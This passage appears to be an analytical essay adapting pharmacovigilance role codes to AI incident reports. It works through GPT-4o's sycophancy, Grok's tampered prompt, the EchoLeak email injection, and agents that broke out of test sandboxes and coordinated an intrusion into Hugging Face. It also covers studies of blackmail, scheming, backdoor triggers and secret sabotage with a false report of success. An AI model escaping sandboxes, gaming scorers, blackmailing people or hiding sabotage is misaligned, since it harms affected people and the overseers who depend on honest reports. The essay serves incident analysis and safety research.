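| The same instruction is harmless until the shop switches to a new model | Base model and system prompt interacting | System prompt suspect, in a susceptible patient |

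The role codes fail most clearly on the invented refund rule. A report needs at least one suspect to be valid, so the shop would have to list a prompt or customer that was not at fault. Reports from many shops using the same faulty model would then list many different prompts as suspects, while the model, the one thing the reports had in common, would be recorded in the medical history.

In the leak, a report that treats the model as the patient would lead the shop to fix its email tool but leave the habit in place. One could keep the mapping by counting the shop's fine-tuning as a drug given to the model. Jeong calls fine-tuning a treatment and compares it to chemotherapy because it affects the whole system. But if the shop's fine-tuning is a drug, the developer's must be too, and the patient would be the raw network before any fine-tuning, which the shop has never used.

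Jeong's format is less limited because it adds an assessment on four axes: the model itself, its instructions, the fit between the two, and the context. When the axes are applied to the overly flattering GPT-4o, the fault lies in the update to the model and not in ChatGPT's standard instructions. So Jeong can find a model at fault, but by diagnosing it rather than giving it a role. Tools and the conversation so far both fall under context, so the shop's email tool would have no axis of its own.

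The component mapping also has no equivalent of the patient. Drugs interact inside a person who has illnesses of her own, and she suffers the reaction. The shop's customer did not take the email tool as a patient takes a drug, and her sister wasn't even in the conversation. The report therefore needs a separate section for the people affected.

For incident reports, it is still better to treat the components as the drugs, because a model is a product that somebody made and can replace. Its known tendencies then correspond to a medicine's listed side effects, which count as evidence against the medicine when they appear. Treating the model as the patient suits a developer studying how one model reacts to many prompts, who already knows which model is involved and may well want its whole history in one place.

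### One role for the report, or one for each behavior

A single role for the whole report may suit AI incidents even less than it suits drug reactions, since an agent may take many steps before anyone checks them. For example, in the conversation about the sister, the agent might also promise double the correct refund because the order database lists the sofa twice.

| Component | Sister receives the order history | Customer is promised too much money | Role for the whole report |
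|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Interacting, A | Concomitant | Interacting |
| Email tool | Interacting, A | Concomitant | Interacting |
| Order database | Concomitant | Suspect | Suspect |
| Base model, system prompt, scaffold, user input | Concomitant | Concomitant | Concomitant |

If the report had only the last column, a search for privacy leaks with a suspect database would return it, although nobody thinks the database leaked anything. Assigning a role to each pair of component and behavior prevents this.

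An obvious objection is that assigning a role to each component for each behavior takes a lot of work. The report above has seven components and three behaviors, so it would need twenty-one judgments. In unprompted drug reports, reporters usually leave their part of the grid that links drugs to reactions empty. Making every listed component concomitant for every behavior unless the reporter chooses otherwise would remove most of the work. That report would then need three entries, and a report of a single behavior would need no more than it does now.

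A more serious problem is that the way behaviors are divided up can hide an interaction. Suppose a reporter splits the leak into two behaviors, "the agent wrote to a third party" and "the agent included the full order history". The email tool would then be suspect for one and the fine-tuning for the other, and no pair would be coded as interacting, although neither behavior alone would have done any harm. The list should therefore contain only outcomes, meaning what reached or happened to somebody, and the agent's steps should go in the written account. Sidhu and colleagues similarly ask reporters to describe observable behavior and avoid causal explanations. They also list the question of where a single AI incident begins and ends as an open problem, which pair coding doesn't solve. If the sister forwards the order history to a friend, the reporter still has to decide whether that is a new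 outcome or the same one.

A component's role for the whole report can come automatically from its component-behavior pairs. A component that is interacting for any behavior is coded interacting, since interacting components already count as suspects. One that is suspect for some behavior and interacting for none is coded suspect. Researchers can use this single code for a quick count of reports and the pairs for studying leaks.

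## Four AI incidents coded by role

The furniture shop's leak is invented, so every fact about it is available and the coding is clear-cut. The four incidents below, from 2025 and 2026, are real, and the public knows only what the people involved have chosen to describe.

Each role is also marked by the type of evidence for it. *Documented* means somebody who could examine the component has described its part in the event. *Inferred* means nobody in that position has done so, but the published facts point to one role. *Unknown* means the published facts fit more than one role. A documented role is still an opinion, often that of the company that made the component.

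### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

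OpenAI makes these updates by training the model further. In the last stage, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

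OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. It believes the changes weakened the model's main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. Similarly, phenobarbital weakened the effect of the patient's apixaban, though the apixaban dose hadn't changed.

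Here is an invented example of how two harmless changes can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while a second signal, which reflects what users like, scores them 0.5 and 1.0. The main signal starts with 80% of the weight, and each of two changes to the training lowers that weight by five percentage points.

| Training | Weight of main signal | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
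|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 80% | 0.820 | 0.760 |
| Either change alone | 75% | 0.800 | 0.775 |
| Both changes | 70% | 0.780 | 0.790 |

The honest reply still scores higher with either change alone, but the two together make the training favour flattery, so a developer who tested the changes one at a time would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI does not give the real weights, so nobody outside the company can check whether the April update worked this way.

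How to code the training depends on who is reporting. OpenAI can alter each training change separately, so it would list them separately and code them as interacting. OpenAI says only that the changes "may have played a part", but that is enough to document this role because the code requires only a suspicion. A user can't separate the changes, so a user's report would treat the developer's training as part of the base model and code that model as suspect compared with the previous version. The field that records what each entry is part of would connect the two reports.

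OpenAI's view also changed within days. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the update's focus on short-term feedback, so feedback would be coded as the only suspect. The second described feedback as one of several interacting changes. A database that kept only the first account would miss the interaction, which is a good reason to allow follow-up reports, as drug regulators do.

The system prompt is harder to code. Outsiders suspected it early, and MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* linked to posts about a prompt change that "may have caused this". OpenAI didn't blame the prompt, but said that editing it on Sunday night reduced much of the harm. The edit was closer to the vitamin K in the warfarin case than to a positive dechallenge, because an instruction not to flatter can help whatever made the model flatter. OpenAI doesn't say whether it had also changed the prompt when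 it released the update. The prompt is therefore concomitant, and this role is only inferred.

The rollback doesn't separate the causes either, because it removed all the training changes at once and began within a day of the prompt edit. The recovery is good evidence that the update as a whole caused the problem, but it doesn't show whether the thumbs signal would have been harmless without the other changes.

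OpenAI had seen ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Memory is therefore suspect in some conversations and concomitant in most, so a report about one user would need to record whether memory was on. As far as anyone knows, the users' messages were ordinary, so they are concomitant. Their clicks on the thumbs buttons were training data, so they belong under OpenAI's training changes, not user input.

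OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch, but this obvious explanation has no entry. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it. The missing test doesn't count as "absent though intended" because OpenAI hadn't yet made such a test part of its launch process. A launch test also checks the company's decision to release a model and doesn't run when a user opens a chat, so its absence belongs in the written account.

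### Grok's remarks on South Africa

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok answered unrelated questions on the social network X with replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* repeats examples that Wired collected, including questions about a streaming service's new name and a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

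xAI explained on Thursday that somebody had changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 on Wednesday morning, Pacific time, without authorisation. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI didn't name the person. It restored the earlier prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*.

The system prompt is clearly suspect, and its role is documented, but a coder has to read xAI's own statement. Reuters' *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025) paraphrased the statement as a change to Grok's "response software", and a coder who read only that story might suspect the scaffold.

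It is less clear whether the model is merely concomitant. Under the codebook, a base model is concomitant if comparable models would probably have done the same, and most chatbots follow their system prompts. The events of the day before also point to the prompt. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had shared a post claiming that a row of white crosses marked murdered white farmers. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* reports that when users asked Grok about the post, it replied that the crosses stood for farmers of any race. So Grok could discuss the subject sensibly under the old prompt.

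That comparison keeps the model and changes the prompt. Judging the model would require running another model with the changed prompt, and xAI has reported no such test. The result would depend on what the instruction was. If it told Grok to mention South Africa in every reply, any model that follows instructions would have done so, and Grok's model would be concomitant. If it told Grok what to say when the subject came up, the model misapplied it by raising the subject in reply to a question about baseball, and the model and the prompt would be interacting.

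xAI's phrase about a response "on a political topic" slightly favours the second reading, but it may be only a loose summary. The only text of the instruction that Platformer mentions came from Grok itself, and Platformer warns that chatbots make such things up. The scaffold could also have contributed, for example if the code inserted the instruction next to each user's question so that it looked like part of the request. The model is best coded as concomitant for now, with the role marked as inferred, and the scaffold's role is unknown.

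xAI went further after another failure two months later. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic and other extremist remarks, and xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, which was active for 16 hours. Wccftech's *Grok Meltdown* quotes xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". But according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, an outdated instruction had slipped into the system prompt and led the bot to mirror the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones. Another model might have copied the jokes and refused to copy the extremism. xAI's statement shows that the model hadn't changed, which doesn't mean that it made no difference. Warfarin hadn't changed either.

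The identifier is also a problem. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts. But the programmer Simon Willison found that a line of the prompt that xAI blamed in July was missing from the published history. A coder relying on the public copy would have recorded the wrong prompt.

The May incident also exposes a gap in the codebook. User input has a note for whether it was ordinary, mistaken or hostile, but the system prompt has no such note, so the form can't show that somebody changed the prompt without permission. Drug reports have an extra field that can mark a product as counterfeit. A similar mark for unauthorised changes would be worth adding to every component.

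xAI also admitted that somebody had got around its code review for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Like OpenAI's launch tests, the review is a check on staff and goes in the written account. The safeguards within Grok are unknown. xAI promised a monitoring team for answers "not caught by automated systems", which suggests that some automatic check existed, but not whether it ran on these replies.

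### EchoLeak and the hostile email

Security researchers found EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw that let a hostile email extract private information from Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the public notices describe what an attacker could do with it. A drug report like this would be invalid because it has no identifiable patient. The codes below therefore describe how the leak would work, not what happened to a particular person.

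The codebook places hostile text in the entry for the tool that brought it in, here Copilot's access to the user's email. Ezell and colleagues also fault the scaffold for its lack of filtering. The leak required both a hostile email and a scaffold that let through the instructions and the outgoing data, so email access and the scaffold are both interacting. The role of email access is documented, since the attack consists of sending such an email, but the scaffold's role is inferred, because the public notices don't describe how Copilot's filters worked.

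EchoLeak looks like the perfect case for the code "absent though intended", but an outsider can't use it. The harmful text might have got through in any of three ways:

| What happened to the filter | Code | What Microsoft would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| It was on and missed the text | Suspect | Improve it |
| Microsoft meant it to be on, but it was off | Absent though intended | Switch it on and find out why it was off |
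| Nobody had planned such a filter | No separate entry; the scaffold's role covers it | Build one |

To choose among them, a reader would need to know how the filters were designed and have some evidence of what Microsoft had planned before the researchers found the flaw. Microsoft's repair doesn't help, because stopping the leak is compatible with all three. The safeguard's role is therefore unknown.

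The model's role is also unclear. A different model might have ignored the hidden instructions, but nobody has published a comparison, and the public accounts don't identify the model version. If the system prompt told Copilot to treat the contents of emails as information and never as instructions, the prompt is concomitant and the case for coding the model as suspect is stronger. If it didn't, the prompt is suspect because it left out a necessary instruction. The user's input, if there was any, is concomitant.

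### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The agents in the test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August, together with a longer technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI, published their own findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which tests AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

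The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and bring back a secret code called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to keep it off the internet and out of contact with the other agents. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' products have.

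The sandboxes shared one service that supplied software packages. From 8 July, agents used weaknesses in this service to leave each other messages and reach the internet. According to Wijk and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the unofficial message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI states in its technical report that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

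OpenAI blames a rare "confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. This is close to a drug interaction, and the codes for the model, the test harness, the task and the isolation measures follow fairly directly.

Two models were involved. An internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The second was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards.

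OpenAI was reporting on its own models, so it could judge their training separately. Its staff reviewed the written reasoning from one of the internal model's training runs and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had risen during the run. The training had rewarded some of this cheating. One agent, asked to recreate a software library, broke into the place that held the original, copied it and earned a reward. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also increased. The internal model's training is therefore coded as interacting, and this role is documented. The role of the underlying network before this training is unknown.

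GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement does not establish that any capable model would have behaved in the same way. On 19 July a third model, trained differently from the internal one, also gained access to OpenAI's own systems. But agents running the internal model had set up the July message board, and the third model used material that earlier agents had left behind. Neither case shows what would have happened without the internal model.

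GPT-5.6 Sol needs its own role for each outcome. It was a minor contributor to most of the intrusion, but one of its agents copied a small part of a private dataset into a public one. GPT-5.6 Sol is the obvious suspect for that copying, and the internal model contributed at most through its agents' earlier posts. A report with one role per model would miss this difference.

**The test harness** was the scaffold that OpenAI put around the models for the test, with a short, generic system prompt. After the incident, OpenAI built a new test to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task. Using the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's commercial products could cut that rate by a factor of more than 100. This is the best evidence about any component in the four incidents, because OpenAI changed the harness and prompt and measured the difference.

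However, OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so their effects can't be separated, just as the doctor couldn't separate the effects of warfarin and clarithromycin after stopping both. The technical report also names the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another, where it calls the experiments preliminary. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, and the fall might be smaller in a real incident, where agents can recruit each other. The harness and prompt are coded as interacting as a pair, but the role of each alone is unknown.

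The harness also set how much reasoning each agent could do. Some agents were allowed far more than OpenAI's customers can buy, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to find and join the message board. The codebook has no field for this limit, though recording it would be as useful here as recording the dose is in a drug report.

**The task.** Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents who looked for ways to cheat had usually received one of these by accident. OpenAI was the user in this test, so the task is user input, and its defect makes it mistaken input. The task's role is interacting, and that role is documented.

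The rule about vague requests to the furniture shop should probably cover requests that are vague or difficult, but not requests that can't be met at all. OpenAI didn't mean to set impossible tasks, and it named them as a contributing cause in its own explanation. Extending the rule to these tasks would make them ordinary input, and so concomitant, on the argument that an agent should be able to say when it can't solve a task.

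The accounts differ about why agents attacked Hugging Face in particular. OpenAI stresses that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main aim was to find out how the automatic scorer worked, since many agents had already obtained their flags by cheating. In their written reasoning, those agents assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They had read this in a public paper about ExploitGym, which was correct about the original test but misled some agents because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. Under the codebook, the paper's text is also a contributing cause and is grouped with the unauthorised internet access that brought it in.

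**The isolation measures.** The isolation was on but failed, so it isn't coded as absent. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but agents combined several previously unknown weaknesses in the package service. Better isolation would have kept them away from Hugging Face whatever their aims. The sandbox is therefore coded as an interacting safeguard and the package service as an interacting tool, and both roles are documented.

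The messages from other agents also came through the package service, so they go in its entry. They had a visible effect. One agent wrote in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems was out of scope, and it waited until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon joined in. Some refused and wrote that the activity was unethical. They had much the same components as the others, so a role code can only explain a tendency.

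**Safeguards that were off.** OpenAI deliberately left out some of its commercial safeguards, so they can't be coded "absent though intended". They are part of the difference between the two harnesses. Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads an agent's written reasoning and flags signs of misconduct, is harder to code. OpenAI used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. If a policy in force in July required monitoring for such tests, the monitors were absent though intended. OpenAI has published no such policy, so the monitors' role is unknown.

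This result is unsatisfactory because OpenAI treats the lack of monitoring as one of the main lessons. The code covers only safeguards that somebody forgot, so it doesn't record the absence of one that nobody thought to require.

The codes also omit human decisions. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the package service for messages. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run. These facts go in the written account, where an investigator may find them more useful than any of the codes.

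Six components, almost all of those in this incident, are coded as interacting. The shared letter doesn't distinguish the training and the impossible tasks, which explain why agents tried to cheat, from the sandbox and the package service, which explain how they got out. Giving the two groups different letters would also be wrong, because neither group would have led to the break-in without the other.

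Outsiders have checked only part of this. Wijk and colleagues looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, and their remit excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's planned response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at those days. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The roles for the task and the message board therefore have some independent support, but the role for training depends entirely on OpenAI's account.

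### The four codings side by side

In the table, "A" marks components that interacted with each other in the same incident. The table leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol's separate role in the Hugging Face incident.

| Component | GPT-4o update | Grok, May 2025 | EchoLeak | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Concomitant (inferred) | Concomitant (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Developer's training | Several changes interacting, A (documented) | Part of the base model | Part of the base model | Interacting, A (documented) |
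| System prompt | Concomitant (inferred) | Suspect, unauthorised change (documented) | Unknown | Interacting, A, jointly with the scaffold (documented) |
| Scaffold | Concomitant (inferred) | Unknown | Interacting, A (inferred) | Interacting, A, jointly with the system prompt (documented) |
| Tools | Memory: suspect in some conversations (documented) | Unknown | Email access: interacting, A, hostile text (documented) | Package service: interacting, A (documented) |
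| User input | Concomitant (inferred) | Concomitant (documented) | Concomitant (inferred) | Task: interacting, A, mistaken (documented) |
| Safeguards | No entry | Unknown | Unknown | Sandbox: interacting, A (documented); monitoring: unknown |

In the GPT-4o update, the base model is the network as it was before the April changes. It is coded as concomitant because OpenAI describes its updates as new rounds of post-training, and the previous version, which presumably used the same network, behaved better.

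Public information isn't enough to assign a role to the model or to Copilot's system prompt in EchoLeak. In the Grok case, nobody outside xAI can tell whether the scaffold contributed, and the model's role could change from concomitant to interacting if xAI published the instruction. OpenAI names only three of the areas in which it changed GPT-4o's training, so a reader can't list all the interacting parts or say which of them mattered. In the Hugging Face case, the open questions are how to divide the effect between the harness and the prompt, and what the network was like before its training.

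Information about safeguards is missing most consistently. In three of the four incidents, a reader can't tell whether a particular safeguard was on, off by mistake, or never planned. Companies understandably avoid describing their filters, because a description helps attackers. But they could say whether a filter was running without explaining how it works, and that would be enough to choose a code.

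According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has proposed that investigators of such incidents establish which models were involved, what the conditions were, and which safeguards were active. The answers would fill many of the unknown cells. METR also wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior, which is harder to establish. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could provide the basic facts sooner.

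## Rerunning an AI system with parts changed

Rerunning the systems could settle many of the roles marked "unknown" in these four incidents. Doctors can seldom risk a rechallenge, but a developer can run an agent on the same task hundreds of times in a closed environment where its emails reach nobody. The developer can also change one component at a time, which a doctor treating a bleeding patient usually can't do.

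### Four sets of runs

Testing two suspected components takes four sets of runs: a baseline with neither change, each change alone, and both changes. For the furniture shop's leak, the baseline is the configuration that worked, the parent model with the old email tool. The shop then tries the fine-tuned model with the old tool, the parent model with the new tool, and the fine-tuned model with the new tool. Every run starts with the same customer message and order data.

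A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same agent can send out the order history in one run and a plain confirmation in the next. The shop therefore has to run each set repeatedly and compare how often each one ends in a leak.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI ran only the baseline and a version with both the harness and the system prompt changed. Running the old prompt in the new harness, and the new prompt in the old harness, would show whether one of the changes caused most of the effect.

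The arithmetic is easiest with invented numbers. Suppose the shop had written a new system prompt, A, that asks for fuller emails, and had connected a new email tool, B. It runs each combination many times and finds these leak rates:

| | Old tool | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 1% | 2% |
| Prompt A | 3% | 20% |

Prompt A adds 2 percentage points by itself and tool B adds 1. If the two together only added their separate excesses, the rate with both would be 1 + 2 + 1 = 4%. This is the additive baseline. The shop measured 20%, and the difference is the interaction contrast:

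20 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 16 points

The formula adds 1 back because the 3 and the 2 both include the baseline, so subtracting them removes it twice.

By this estimate, of every 20 leaks with both changes in place, one would have happened anyway, two come from the prompt alone, one from the tool alone, and 16 from the combination. The shop can't tell which kind the sister's email was, but the combination is the most likely explanation.

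The expected leak rate can also be calculated by multiplying the two effects. Prompt A triples the rate and tool B doubles it, so together they could be expected to raise it sixfold, to 6%. The measured 20% is far above both this figure and the additive one. If the shop had measured 6%, there would have been an interaction by the additive standard but not by the multiplicative one.

The four rates also show whether the two components meet the codebook's test for interacting, which is that an ordinary replacement for either one would probably have prevented the misbehavior. Going back to the old prompt cuts the rate from 20% to 2%, and going back to the old tool cuts it to 3%, so both components get the code "interacting". Besides documented, inferred and unknown, there could be a fourth mark, *tested*, for roles based on measured rates.

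With 200 runs in each set, the 16-point contrast has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 22 points, so the interaction is clear. Small interactions take many more runs to detect. If the rate with both changes had been 6%, the contrast would have been only 2 points, and the shop would have needed about 2,300 runs per set to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero.

### Dividing the blame with Shapley values

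A manager may want one number for each component. The usual method comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint result among the players who produced it. It imagines adding the components one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds. With two components there are two orders:

| Order | Prompt A adds | Tool B adds |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt first, then tool | 2 points (1% to 3%) | 17 points (3% to 20%) |
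| Tool first, then prompt | 18 points (2% to 20%) | 1 point (1% to 2%) |
| Average | 10 points | 9 points |

The two averages add up to 19 points, the whole rise from 1% to 20%, but they don't show the interaction. Imagine another shop where the leak rate is 1% at baseline, 11% with the prompt alone, 10% with the tool alone and 20% with both. Its Shapley values are also 10 and 9, but its interaction contrast is zero. The original shop can almost stop the leaks by undoing either change, while the other shop has to undo both because undoing only one would still leave a leak rate of 10% or 11%.

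The Shapley values match because the method splits the 16 points of interaction evenly, adding 8 to what each component contributes by itself. Shapley values divide a total fairly, but a report that includes them should also include the contrast.

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an AI agent built from four modules, for planning, reasoning, acting, and reflecting on failures. Each module calls a language model, which at baseline was Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The researchers swapped a stronger model into every possible combination of modules, sixteen in all, and measured how often the agent succeeded at tasks such as shopping, mathematics and formal proofs.

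Each module's Shapley value comes from eight comparisons, one for each combination of the other three. The comparisons are weighted so that the groups with none, one, two or three other modules already swapped each count for a quarter of the result. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the stronger model, success in mathematics rose from 18.0% to 83.4%. The action module accounted for 44 points of that rise, reasoning for 13, and planning and reflection for 4 each.

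The sixteen underlying rates are more informative than these four shares. In algebra, giving Claude only the planning module lowered success from 21.6% to 18.4%. Success rose to 63.2% with planning and action, and to 78.0% when reasoning was added. Someone who saw only planning's small positive share would not guess that this change could lower success by itself.

The shares also depend on the baseline. They changed when Yang and colleagues repeated one task with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the starting model. Pairs of test models kept the same ranking 92% of the time for reasoning but only 58% for reflection, where chance would give 50%.

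The study measured success, but the arithmetic is the same if the shop counts leaks instead. Researchers have since studied smaller parts. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) applies Shapley values to an agent's skills, which are packaged instructions for particular kinds of work, and *SkillShapley* (2026) applies them to the steps within a skill.

### The cost of testing everything

Six components with two versions each make 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and 200 runs of each come to 12,800. This is affordable for a chatbot that answers one question, but agents can work for much longer. In the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. At 10 hours each, 12,800 runs would take more than fourteen years if run one after another. A developer can run many at once but still has to pay for all of them.

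Rare misbehavior takes even more runs to measure. If the shop sees no leaks in 300 runs, the true rate could still be about 1%, because a system that leaks once in a hundred runs will show no leaks in 300 runs about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate after a series with no leaks is 3 divided by the number of runs, so the shop would need 3,000 clean runs to rule out a rate of one in a thousand. At that rate, a shop with 50,000 conversations a month would have about 50 leaks a month, while 200 test runs would most likely show none.

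The shop can save runs by starting from the configuration that misbehaved. It runs that configuration unchanged, then with each component alone restored to its earlier version, and finally with all of them restored. Six components need eight sets, or 1,600 runs. In the worked example, restoring the old prompt lowers the rate by 18 points and restoring the old tool lowers it by 17. These falls add up to 35 points, though the rate had risen by only 19. When the separate falls add up to more than the whole rise, some components must be interacting, and the shop can use its remaining runs to find out which.

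Another shortcut is to start from the baseline and test every change alone and in pairs, which takes 22 sets, or 4,400 runs. This would miss a behavior that needs three changes at once. The Hugging Face break-in may have needed at least three, since better isolation, solvable tasks or a different model might each have prevented it.

### Experiments that varied two conditions

The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent acts against the people it works for in pursuit of some goal. A model working in a fictional company learned that an engineer was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. The study varied whether the model's assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans and whether the model was threatened with replacement. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer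 in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. A blackmail rate alone can't show whether a model needed both the conflict and the threat, so the two have to be varied separately.

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, ran a four-set design on a larger scale, with 400 scenarios. Each had a harmless task that the agent could complete honestly, such as a security audit at a bank. To the task they added a long-term goal (for example, making itself hard to remove), or pressure (a warning that it would lose its contract if it found nothing), or both. They counted how often the agent schemed, meaning it secretly pursued a goal its users had not set for the task.

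| Condition | Runs with scheming |
|---|---|
| Neither | 22% to 32%, depending on the model |
| Pressure alone | 2 to 8 points higher |
| Goal alone | 74% to 81% in Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 32B, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Both | Little higher than with the goal alone |

Pressure added a few points by itself and little on top of a goal, so the interaction contrast is close to zero and may be slightly negative. The goal is a strong suspect, and pressure is at most a weak one. Both were lines in the system prompt, which a report that follows the codebook would list as a single suspect entry. The experiment can show which line mattered.

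These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it when given a goal and a hint, which probably also makes the goal's effect look larger than it would in randomly chosen scenarios. Another language model judged the runs. In a check against human judgment, its accuracy and its precision (the share of flagged runs that humans also called scheming) were both 83.03%, and it missed no real cases. These three results are possible together only if it flagged nearly every run. The check therefore can't show how often the judge wrongly flags an honest agent, and some of the 22% to 32% may be false alarms. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

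Fine-tuning can also interact with user input. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In one version of the experiment, the training data contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. The resulting models gave harmful answers when a question included the phrase and rarely otherwise. A tester who reran such a model on questions without the phrase would wrongly rule out the fine-tuning as a cause, just as six years of uneventful warfarin use seemed to rule out warfarin.

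### The same scenarios on current models

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the 2025 blackmail scenario, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. Varying the conditions on these newer models would give four rates of zero and a contrast of zero, which would not show how the conditions combine.

Anthropic then used the scenarios to study training, keeping the tests fixed and changing the training data. Training on examples in which the model resisted similar temptations lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the same examples so that the model also deliberated about its values, the rate fell to 3%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

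Anthropic also wanted to know which stage of training the behavior came from. Later training might have rewarded it by accident, or the network might have acquired it earlier and kept it through later training. To find out, Anthropic gave a smaller model a reduced version of the later training. The misalignment rate fell slightly and soon leveled off, which favors the second explanation. The later training had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, and its effects hadn't carried over to agents that could send emails. In the codebook's terms, the base network is suspect, but the later training has no obvious code because it was present and worked as intended in chats.

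If a developer has trained a model on something close to the incident, rerunning the incident mostly measures that training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero on a blackmail test after training on made-up situations that resembled it, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed the 2025 study with new scenarios. In one, an agent working on a fictional research project at an AI company has objected to an experiment on welfare grounds, and the project lead overrules it. The researchers changed only the model, running the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one case, it replaced a file the experiment depended on with zeros and reported a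 successful run. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly, although most of them sometimes halted or altered the work and told the team.

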